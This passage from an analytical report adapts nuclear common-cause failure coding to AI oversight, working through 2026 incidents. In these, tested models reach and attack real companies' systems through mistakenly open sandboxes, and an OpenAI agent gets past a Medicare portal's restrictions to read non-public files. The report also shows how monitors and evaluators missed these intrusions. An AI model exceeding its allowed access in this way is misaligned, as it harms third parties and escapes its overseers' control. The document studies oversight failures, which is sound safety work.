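But 0.275 isn't an estimate of risk. The 0.5 is a convention, since nobody has measured whether a vague warning fails half the time. The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently once the event has begun, which is odd for a common-cause failure. If the institute fails only when the evaluator does, the probability that all three fail is 0.10 instead of 0.05. The NRC can add up vectors from many events and compare them with counts of independent failures, but AI oversight lacks both kinds of data.

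The results are also sensitive to single judgements. If a second analyst gives the institute a D instead of an I, the probability that all three layers fail rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

### One contractor and four developers

Irregular, the security company that tested Astra, also tests models for other developers. In several of its tests in 2026, models got into real organisations' computer systems because the test environment mistakenly had internet access. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reports that Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about the problem in late July, and that the four companies disclosed it separately, with Google last.

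Anthropic's incidents belong in this group, since Anthropic names Irregular as its evaluation partner. Meta confirmed in early August that Irregular was involved (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's incident happened in May, and the company blamed a bug in the test environment (TechRadar, *Google's Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI 'capture-the-flag' testing*). OpenAI's model attacked a website that had the same name as a fictional target (The Indian Express, *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?*). That incident was separate from the July attack on Hugging Face.

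The time factor depends on when the faults existed, not on when the companies disclosed them. The disclosures were weeks apart, which could mislead a coder into treating the failures as unrelated. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April and Google's from May, and nobody noticed either until July.

The number of events is harder to establish. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the public disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. But Anthropic counted three incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed (quoted on Willison's blog, 2026). Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that the three Anthropic models involved were each working on a different scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of using ambiguous language that made several compromises sound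 like one incident (quoted in The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, 2026).

Irregular and Woodward are both partly right. The clash between a fictional company's name and a real one explains OpenAI's case and only one of Anthropic's. Internet access that should have been blocked explains them all. ICDE's rule is to choose the level of cause that the failures share, so the event cause is the access error. That error still produced several events, and a coder who copied Irregular's wording would record too few.

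Irregular has an interest in describing the problem as one issue, because several separate faults would look worse. Google's mention of a bug in the test environment supports Irregular's account. The public evidence that the same cause applied to Meta is mainly Irregular's statement. Irregular declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected, so a coder working in early August would have had to leave the number of exposed clients open. Irregular later wrote that it timed its report to follow public comments from all relevant customers, but Google's disclosure came more than a month after that.

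The four developers aren't backups for one another, since Google's checks wouldn't stop Meta's model. In the equivalent nuclear case, ICDE makes a separate record for each plant and adds a comment linking them. A coder should do the same for each developer, then ask which layers could have detected that a model had left its test.

For Anthropic, the candidate layers are Irregular, which ran the tests, and Anthropic itself, which could read the transcripts. Neither noticed the problem until Anthropic began its review on 23 July. If both were responsible for checking, both score C. It is unclear whether Anthropic should have been reading the transcripts before then. If not, only one layer was exposed, and this record doesn't describe a common-cause failure.

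The best candidate for a shared cause is what Anthropic called a "misunderstanding" with Irregular. It left the machines open to the internet while the models' instructions described them as closed. If both companies believed the machines were closed, neither had much reason to look for real intrusions. In the checklist, this is a system layout tie because both layers relied on the same wrong information about the test.

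But Irregular says it missed the incidents partly because logs of hacking tests are full of suspicious activity, and because the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into the run. A medium score for the shared cause is therefore fair, which makes the common-cause part 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, one of the same models, took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test at UK AISI, where testers had given it internet access on purpose. A coder who grouped events by what the model did would put this incident with Irregular's cases, but the access error can't be the cause of both. The model's behaviour may link them, as the internal environment row would suggest, but the two tests differed so much that Low seems the highest defensible score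 for a shared cause.

The companies' response resembled the way nuclear staff checked other valves after finding one weak locking pin. Anthropic started its review after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and told Irregular what it had found on 27 July. Irregular notified the other developers within days. If Anthropic had kept its findings private, Google might have learned about its May incident much later.

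### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

The main dates come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order. The table gives Australian dates.

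| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent reads the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
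| 19 September | Australia's AI Safety Institute learns of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI could have noticed the intrusion in June by monitoring its agent, and Services Australia by monitoring its portal. Both layers missed it, so both score C. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

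The two misses seem to have had separate causes. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. This suggests that OpenAI had no such alarm, or a weaker one, in June. The agency has given no comparable explanation for its miss, but the portal was a legacy system. The two organisations also had different staff, and OpenAI was watching an agent while the agency was watching a website.

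Still, a shared cause is conceivable. Perhaps neither organisation expected an AI agent doing routine research to behave like an intruder. Kwon did mention that the situation was new, but he was explaining why OpenAI had waited to tell anyone. This hypothesis is about as speculative as blaming bad training for two different pump leaks, so the shared-cause factor is Low and the common-cause part is 0.1.

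Without a public explanation of why nobody at the agency noticed, a strict coder might follow ICDE's default rule and enter High, and the same two failures would score 1 instead of 0.1. The government's review could resolve the question if it provides that explanation.

A different problem delayed the response after August. OpenAI took 29 days to contact the agency, and told ITPro that it had been "validating and investigating the facts" (*Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*). It then wrote to a public inbox that staff checked only once a day. The security team saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the AI Safety Institute heard nothing for nine days. Under step one's rules, OpenAI's delay counts as a failure to report.

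It also exposed a tie that belongs in the "referral" row. No government body had found the breach itself, so none could respond until it received OpenAI's message. A coder should keep this tie separate from the two missed detections, or the case will look like stronger evidence for the original nuclear categories than it is.

OpenAI has since promised to notify affected organisations even when it has only partial information. KBC reports that OpenAI told the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours. That is a good sign, but quicker notice doesn't help when OpenAI misses the incident. An alarm on the government's side would mean that detection no longer depended on OpenAI alone.

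OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. If the same monitoring gap was behind many of these incidents, one cause affected many organisations. But the organisations weren't backing each other up, so the total doesn't count as 100 failures of oversight. The group in each record should still be the layers responsible for noticing a particular intrusion.

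### The two records side by side

| Field | Anthropic's tests at Irregular | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Notice that a model under test has reached real systems | Notice that an agent has read non-public files |
| Exposed layers | Irregular; Anthropic, if it had the job of checking | OpenAI; Services Australia |
| Failure mode | Failure to detect | Failure to detect |
| Impairments | C, C | C, C |
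| Event cause | Misunderstanding about internet access | Probably weak monitoring at OpenAI; unknown at the agency |
| Coupling factor | Same wrong information about the test (HS) | None found |
| Shared-cause factor | Medium (0.5) | Low (0.1) |
| Time factor | 1 | 1 |
| Common-cause part | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The time factor is 1 in both cases because the two layers missed the same intrusions as they happened. The impairments are also identical, so the difference in the last row comes entirely from the shared-cause factor, the most subjective score in the record.

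### How far analysts agree

There is little evidence that nuclear analysts agree with one another. In the 1980s, EPRI ran a study to show that analysts could extract common-cause data from event reports consistently and reproducibly, but its published summary gives no rate of agreement. The study's six broad classes are easier to agree on than the nine causes and more than a dozen coupling codes that ICDE analysts now choose from, so agreement could easily be lower in a modern test.

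The nuclear data also shows signs of inconsistency, such as a single event with both manufacturing and wear codes. In AI oversight, the dispute over how many incidents Irregular had suggests that people may disagree even about the number of events before they choose any codes.

A trial with AI cases would need a measure of agreement. The simplest is the percentage of events that two coders code the same way, but some of that agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the same formula we used in step two to measure the similarity of AI models.

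Suppose two coders score the shared-cause factor for 20 events and agree on 14 (70%). One coder rates 40% of events High, 30% Medium and 30% Low, and the other rates 50% High, 30% Medium and 20% Low. If they chose codes at random with those frequencies, they would agree on 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 35% of events. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.35) = 0.54, so the coders achieved a little over half of the possible improvement over chance.

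The correction for chance matters most when findings are rare. Suppose two people fill in the same 200 cells of the checklist, and each finds 20 ties. They agree on only five ties, but both find nothing in 165 cells, so their overall agreement is 85%. Chance alone would give 82%, and kappa is only 0.17. Reporting only the 85% would hide that the coders mostly found different ties, so a trial should also report how many of the named ties both coders found.

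Kappa is unreliable in small samples. With the figures above, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.85 for 20 events and from about 0.4 to 0.7 for 100 events. Two cases from 2026 can illustrate how to fill in a record, but they are too few to measure whether coders agree.

Since there may not be 100 suitable AI events, coders could first practise on nuclear events for which the Nuclear Energy Agency's public reports give both a description and the official codes. This would show whether newcomers understand the categories, although it wouldn't prove that they could apply them to an AI evaluator.

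The trial should report kappa separately for each field, with special attention to the shared-cause factor, because some disagreements matter more than others. Coders who disagree about whether a shared document counts as a procedure tie or a system layout tie have still found the same tie and would probably look for similar remedies. But if one coder scores the shared cause High and the other scores it Low, the common-cause part changes by a factor of ten.

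### Rules for two coders

The following rules are a proposal, partly based on ICDE's practice of recording the analyst's reasons:

1. Before coding, both people agree on the task, the exposed layers and the definition of failure. They work from the same dated set of documents and give priority to statements from the organisations involved.
2. Each person completes the whole record alone, with a sentence of justification for every code. ICDE makes the justification field optional, but a dispute is very hard to settle without it.
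3. A third person calculates agreement from these original records, before the coders discuss them.
4. If the coders disagree about a fact, they look for a document that settles it. If they find none, they enter "not enough information".
5. If they disagree about what a code means, they rewrite its definition and recode every earlier event that the change affects.
6. If they still disagree, the record keeps both codes and the results of each.

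Averaging the scores would be a mistake. If one coder enters High (1) and the other Low (0.1), the average is 0.55, which is close to Medium, a score neither coder chose. For the Medicare portal, an accurate record of such a dispute would give the common-cause part as either 0.1 or 1, depending on why the agency missed the breach.

Employees of an organisation involved in an event should supply facts but not choose codes. Irregular's engineers know more about the access error than any outsider, but they also have a reason to prefer counting it as one issue rather than several.

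Kappa shows whether the instructions lead people to the same codes, but two coders can agree perfectly and both be wrong, especially if they had the same training or relied on the same press release. As an occasional extra check, the two could start from different sources. For the Medicare case, one coder might read only OpenAI's testimony, which explains why OpenAI waited to write, and the other only the government's emails, which show how long OpenAI's message took to reach the AI Safety Institute.

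## Does the checklist find ties that institution-by-institution analysis misses?

The checklist probably finds some, but fewer than the nuclear comparison might suggest. Researchers who study AI overseers one at a time have already written about most of the subjects on it, including short deadlines and models that recognise tests. The checklist's main advantage is that the analyst has to compare overseers with one another. Nobody seems to have tested whether this uncovers ties that a second careful reader without a checklist would miss.

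### How a study of one institution works

An analyst studying a single overseer looks at its mandate, funding, staff and access to models, then judges whether it could publish a finding the developer dislikes. Recent proposals use similar criteria. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as criteria, and doesn't count evaluators with equity in the company as independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the developer and that everyone else on the audit disclose what they hold. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators also disclose professional and personal conflicts, as financial auditors must. It also recommends settling access rights before a review begins, so the developer can't restrict them once evaluators start finding problems.

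These criteria mostly concern an overseer's relationship with the developer, so they already cover some of the pairs on the checklist. In the running example, good studies of the outside evaluator and the government institute cover each one's ties to the developer, but neither study needs to cover the ties between the evaluator and the institute. A developer and four other overseers make ten pairs, and six of those don't include the developer.

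### What five published analyses cover

The analyses below range from a critical newsletter to a systematic coding of government institutes.

Gyges (2026) answers "No" in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR lacks independence and staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has over it. The best evidence is METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees.

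Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces donors and job moves among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, which wrote the AEF-1 standard. He points out, for example, that a METR board member was previously a founding adviser at Transluce, another evaluator. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), criticises the standard's rules on conflicts of interest.

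In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) discuss the independent verification organisations that California's SB 813 provides for as assessors. They write that developers largely control what gets assessed, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public, and that very short deadlines make it hard for outsiders to reach confident conclusions.

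Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, separate authority over a test's design from control of the computers, data, funding and model access behind it. They coded twelve African evaluation projects and the roles of ten government institutes in three joint testing exercises. The institutes account for 29 records, one per institute per exercise, because the United States skipped the third exercise.

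The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran them and all participants used its scoring system. In the African projects, evaluators who designed their own tests without controlling the resources never had more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows partly from their definitions, which count the ability to run tests as part of independence.

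Apollo Research argues that tests just before a release come too late to catch dangers during the developer's internal use of the model, and that models may recognise that they are being tested.

| Analysis | What it studies | Checklist rows it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gyges | One evaluator, METR | External environment (shared offices); referral (Anthropic can revoke METR's authority) |
| Bak-Coleman, two posts | A group of evaluators and their standard | Test staff; external environment (donors); referral (evaluators need access again next time) |
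| Kalkar and colleagues | Verification organisations | System layout (access); test schedule; operating procedure (limits on reporting); external environment (who pays) |
| Adan and colleagues | Government institutes and African projects | Internal parts (scoring tools); system layout; build quality; test procedure; borrowed verdict (some institutes analyse outputs that others produced) |
| Apollo Research | Outside testing in general | Test schedule; internal environment (models recognise tests) |

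The published analyses cover funding and staff. Kalkar and colleagues and Apollo Research also discuss timing, Apollo Research discusses the model's own behaviour, and Adan and colleagues identify shared scoring tools. Before the search, it was reasonable to expect published analyses to cover funding, staff and mandate well but neglect shared test parts, timing and the model's behaviour. Five analyses can't show how common each subject is in the literature, but one clear example is enough to show that someone covers it. The table has no entries for three of its fourteen rows: operating staff, cancelled check and foreknowledge.

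### Raising a subject and finding a tie

An analyst can discuss deadlines without noticing that two evaluators share one. Kalkar and colleagues present short deadlines as a reason to be cautious about an outside assessment. Someone using the checklist would also ask whether a second evaluator had the same deadline. If so, two clean results are weaker evidence than they seem.

Adan and colleagues come closest to finding such ties, because they record who supplied each institute's tools. In the exercise on AI agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Any institute that relied on those scores shared the errors, even if its funding and staff were independent.

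Comparison can also reveal gaps that several overseers share. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examines 136 legal and policy provisions. Ninety include self-assessment by the developer, and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some offering both. Tests of how much a model adds to what a user could already do appear only twice, in the EU Code of Practice and in the UK institute's 2024 approach to evaluations. A study of one jurisdiction could show that such tests were missing there, but not that they were missing almost everywhere. The researchers found this by comparing the rules, without using any nuclear categories.

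The AEF-1 standard is an example of a tie that a study of one evaluator could easily miss. Adan and colleagues describe AEF-1 as a way to check whether an evaluation had enough access, resources and freedom. Bak-Coleman argues that its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. If he is right, two evaluators could both satisfy the check while having the same kind of hidden conflict. An analyst who judged each evaluator separately against AEF-1 would pass both, because the analyst's criteria would have the same gap.

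According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the Forum's founding members include METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the research organisation RAND, and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the AEF-1 standard. The standard connects private evaluators with a regulator. METR and SecureBio are two of the three evaluators that Anthropic named in October, so this possible weakness affects more than one layer of checks on a single developer.

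The tie may be weak, because AEF-1 sets minimum conditions that Forum members can exceed, and membership doesn't prove that an evaluator relies on the standard. But the checklist's test procedure row covers the written standards that each layer follows, so an analyst using it would check for the tie.

An analyst may be able to find such ties with less work by filling in a single register instead of comparing institutes in pairs. The ten institutes that Adan and colleagues studied make 45 pairs, so the ten original rows of the checklist require 450 answers. A register with a line for each institute and a column for each row would take 100 entries, naming each institute's test sources, toolkit, donors, written standards and so on. Sorting each column would then show which institutes share a supplier.

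A register reveals only the ties that appear in its entries, so somebody still has to compare the contents of tests with different names. But it shows that researchers studying single institutions could find many of the same ties if they recorded names in a common format. The checklist might then be most useful as a form for those researchers to fill in.

### What people reveal that documents don't

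Some ties become known only when insiders disclose them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with private negotiations who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish. One of them said the measures under discussion included having the developer's employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

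Both measures were meant to protect trade secrets, but they would also change the ties between overseers. If employees watched the evaluators, the developer would learn how they test, creating a foreknowledge tie. Limiting evaluators to one developer at a time would remove the coupling between developers that share an evaluator. An analyst with only public documents would not have known about either measure.

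The negotiations also changed quickly. Reuters' sources said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and one source said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had moved on by 8 October. Anthropic replied that this description didn't accurately reflect all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Interviews can reveal ties that documents don't show, but the evidence may be one-sided, disputed or out of date within days.

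Bak-Coleman's second post begins with an invented case, which is a good test for the checklist. Andy and his sister Ann start an AI company with their father as an investor. Andy gives Ann his shares, leaves, and sets up an evaluator with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating Ann's company, she offers him a job at four times his salary, plus equity to replace the shares he gave up. Andy also worries that he won't be invited back unless the evaluation is glowing.

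The test staff row would reveal Andy's previous job, and the external environment row his father's money. Neither row would reliably reveal the job offer or his loyalty to his sister. A register of current shareholdings would miss the shares he gave away. The referral row might show that Andy needs the company's permission to test its models again, but not how much he cares about that.

The case is satire, so it isn't evidence of how often such conflicts happen. METR's disclosure does show that some evaluators are friends with developers' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

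Deference is even harder to find. Suppose a new institute finds signs of a dangerous ability, learns that a better-known evaluator found nothing, and tones down its report. In the documents, this would look like two separate examinations with similar results. An interviewer could ask the institute's staff whether they had ever changed a conclusion after hearing someone else's. If they said yes, the analyst could use the checklist to record the verdict as partly borrowed, but the checklist alone wouldn't uncover the deference.

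Adding a row to the checklist is not enough to capture motives. The referral row can show that two evaluators both depend on the developer for access, but not whether fear of losing that access changes their reports. That depends on the people involved, and the best evidence may be a detailed history of one difficult evaluation.

### What people overlook when a list is incomplete

A checklist can make its users less aware of what it omits. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start.

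One group of experienced mechanics saw a fault tree with seven main branches, including the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and "all other problems." They estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. A second group saw the same tree with three branches missing. They should have counted the failures from those branches under "all other problems," but their estimate for that branch was higher than the first group's by only about half that number. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

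Suppose the missing branches account for 30 of the 100 failures. If "other" grows by only 15, people have wrongly attributed the remaining 15 to the branches they can see. An analyst who completes the AI checklist and finds nothing may be similarly overconfident, and asking "Are there any other ties?" at the end will probably reveal only some of the ties the checklist leaves out.

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch into two made it seem more important. This is a problem for the coupling checklist, which has five original rows for operations and only one for the model's own properties. Those proportions come from the nuclear schemes and were set for reasons unrelated to AI. A model that recognises tests can affect every pair of overseers, so the number of rows on a subject is a poor guide to how much attention it deserves.

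Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the missing-branch effect. People may fail to think of causes they can't see, may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important. They found that failing to think of unseen causes was a broad threat to fault-tree estimates, and that uncertainty about categories sometimes made it worse. It would therefore be sensible for analysts to write down every tie they can think of before they look at the checklist.

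These experiments measured how people divide up a total, not how they search documents for ties, and cars are more familiar than AI oversight. The effect probably carries over, but its size could be quite different.

The people who write investigation methods can have the same problem. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) compares eight accident investigation manuals. All eight assumed that accidents come from several causes combining along a chain, and they generally considered people, technology, organisation and information. The paper argues that the causes an investigation finds reflect its underlying model, and that those causes then become the problems people fix.

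They examined the manuals and didn't watch investigators use them, so an experienced investigator might still notice something that the manual leaves out. But their argument applies to both methods here. People tend to find what they look for, whether that is couplings or conflicts of interest, so the number of findings a method's own users report can't prove its worth.

### Scored checklists in industry

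Engineers in other fields have used common-cause checklists for decades. Some of these checklists estimate β, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes three earlier methods and adds a new one.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Humphreys' method (1987) | Experts weight eight factors in design, operation and environment | β from 0.01% to 30% |
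| IEC 61508-6, part of an international safety standard | The user answers about 40 yes/no questions in eight groups and adds up the scores for "yes" | β from 1% to 10% for sensors and for equipment such as valves; 0.5% to 5% for the logic that controls them |
| Unified Partial Method, the standard approach in the UK nuclear industry | The user scores eight weighted factors, including separation, diversity and safety culture | β from a formula |
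| SINTEF's checklists | The user assesses the causes and defences known for one type of equipment | An adjusted version of an average β from field data |

Wide use doesn't show that the scores are right, and field data from Hauge and colleagues suggest that common assumptions were too optimistic. Working with staff who knew the equipment, they reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They suggest average β values of 11% to 20% for seven groups of equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook.

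All seven averages are also above 10%, the highest value that the IEC list can give for sensors and valves. An engineer who answered "no" to every question would still get a β below the field average. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the IEC list, because Hauge and colleagues also counted simultaneous failures of components that weren't backups for one another, which they acknowledge can raise the estimate.

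Field data don't settle the matter by themselves either. At the six installations, 54 level transmitters, which measure how much liquid is in a tank, had dangerous failures that no automatic check detected. Thirteen of these occurred in three common-cause events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Hauge and colleagues calculate β in three ways:

- Counting every transmitter in a shared event gives 13 / 54, or 24%.
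- Treating each shared event as a pair gives (2 × 3) / (41 + 2 × 3), or 13%.
- A formula that takes the size of each group into account gives 18%, if every group has nine transmitters.

The notifications didn't show which transmitters were in the same group, so the group size of nine was an assumption. If engineers can get figures between 13% and 24% from the same failures, a checklist's figure of 15% is hard to confirm or refute.

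Hauge and colleagues write that a single installation will have too few common-cause failures to verify the β that its checklist gives. Identical events generally didn't recur at other installations, so a checklist that fits one installation perfectly may fit another badly. Hauge and colleagues based their own checklists partly on the same reviews, so only data from elsewhere could properly test them.

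They also criticise the IEC list for responding too little to improvements. Users usually have to improve their answers to several questions before β changes, so separating two components may leave β unchanged.

The coupling checklist for AI shouldn't produce a score, because there is even less data to test one against. A total would also let easy improvements hide a problem that is harder to fix. An evaluator and an institute could gain points for separate offices, donors and managers while still using the same faulty biology questions. A list of named ties gives a regulator something specific to ask about. Two of the industrial lists cover defences as well as causes, which is worth copying because an answer can then record what someone has already done about a tie.

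### A fair trial

The trial would compare two teams, one with the coupling checklist and one with a guide to studying institutions:

1. The organisers choose an oversight group and a task, then collect a fixed, dated set of documents for both teams.
2. They recruit analysts with similar experience and assign them to the teams at random. Each team gets the same number of hours, including the time it needs to learn its method.
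3. Before anyone sees a guide, all the analysts list the ties they can find by themselves.
4. For each tie, the team names the two layers, the shared item, the document that shows it and a cause that could affect both layers through it.
5. Someone outside the teams rewrites all the claims in one format and merges duplicates. This keeps a phrase such as "internal parts" from revealing which team made the claim.
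6. Two checkers who don't know where the claims came from accept or reject each one. The organisers publish the number of rejected claims as well as the accepted ones.

Publishing rejected claims matters because a long list of questions encourages people to make more claims. If the checklist team makes 40 claims and the checkers accept 18, it has created much more work than a team that makes 20 claims and has 15 accepted.

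Merging duplicates requires a written rule for when two reported ties count as the same. One team might report that two evaluators both use the Inspect toolkit, while the other reports that both depend on software from the UK institute. If that software is Inspect, these are the same tie. A looser rule would make the teams appear to agree more, and a stricter one would produce more ties that seem unique to one team.

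A trial with only documents would favour the checklist, because people who study institutions often learn most from interviews. A second round could give both teams the same number of interview hours with the same people. If the institution team then finds many ties that the checklist team misses, the documents left out the ties that institution-by-institution analysis finds best.

### Working out the numbers

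Suppose the checkers accept 18 ties from the checklist team and 15 from the institution team, and nine ties appear in both sets. Together the teams have found 18 + 15 − 9 = 24 distinct ties. Nine came only from the checklist team and six only from the institution team.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many ties both teams missed. The institution team found nine of the checklist team's 18 ties, or half. If it also found half of all the ties that exist, its 15 ties imply a total of 30. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate animal populations by catching, marking and releasing animals, then seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The Chapman estimate adjusts this calculation for small samples:

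total = (18 + 1) × (15 + 1) / (9 + 1) − 1 = 29.4

So there would be about 29 ties in total, about five of which both teams missed. Because the numbers are so small, the 95% interval runs from the 24 ties already found to about 37.

The estimate assumes that a tie found by one method is no more likely than other ties to be found by the second. That is doubtful because both teams read the same documents. Both will easily spot a tie that appears in a press release, and neither will find one that nobody wrote down. The easy ties increase the overlap, so the estimated total is too low.

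The Chapman estimate can be far too low when some ties are harder to find than others. Suppose there are 50 ties, 24 easy to find and 26 hard. The checklist team finds 16 easy ties and two hard ones, and the institution team finds 13 easy ties and two hard ones. Even if the teams search independently within each group, they will have about nine ties in common (24 × 16/24 × 13/24 = 8.7 easy ones, plus 0.2 hard ones). The trial would produce the same counts of 18, 15 and nine, so the estimate would still be about 29. Together, the teams would have missed 26 ties, not the five that the estimate implies.

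The estimate of 29 ties could also be too high. If the checklist team mostly finds shared equipment and the institution team mostly finds conflicts of interest, their lists will overlap less than lists from independent searches would. Only the 24 accepted ties are firm. The estimate suggests that more remain, but how many is uncertain.

### Results that would count against the checklist

The trial needs a control team that, like the first team, studies institutions one at a time, because any second team will find ties that the first one missed. Suppose the first team finds 15 ties, the checklist team adds nine, and the control team adds seven to the same 15. The checklist's advantage is then two ties, not nine. If the control team adds nine or more, the checklist has done no better than an ordinary second reading, and the time would be better spent on a second reading.

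One trial can't settle even this comparison. In the example, the checklist team found nine ties that the other team missed, and the other team found six that the checklist team missed. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about six times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 60–40 advantage, the organisers would need roughly 190 ties that only one team found, or about 13 trials of this size. They would also need several teams for each method, because one talented analyst could make a poor method look good.

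The organisers should agree beforehand on what counts as failure. The nuclear codes would fail if the checkers rejected most of the ties that only the checklist team found, or if almost all the accepted ones came from the four added rows. The simple register might also work as well as the checklist. If a clerk could find the same ties by sorting its supplier names in a spreadsheet, the ten coupling codes would be useful mainly as column headings.

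Even if the checklist clearly outperformed institution-by-institution analysis, that would only show that it finds real ties. To learn whether those ties matter, researchers would have to follow the same overseers for years and see whether pairs with more ties miss the same dangers more often. The Norwegian engineers found too few shared failures to check a β at a single installation, so a study of AI overseers would probably need to pool records from many developers and countries.
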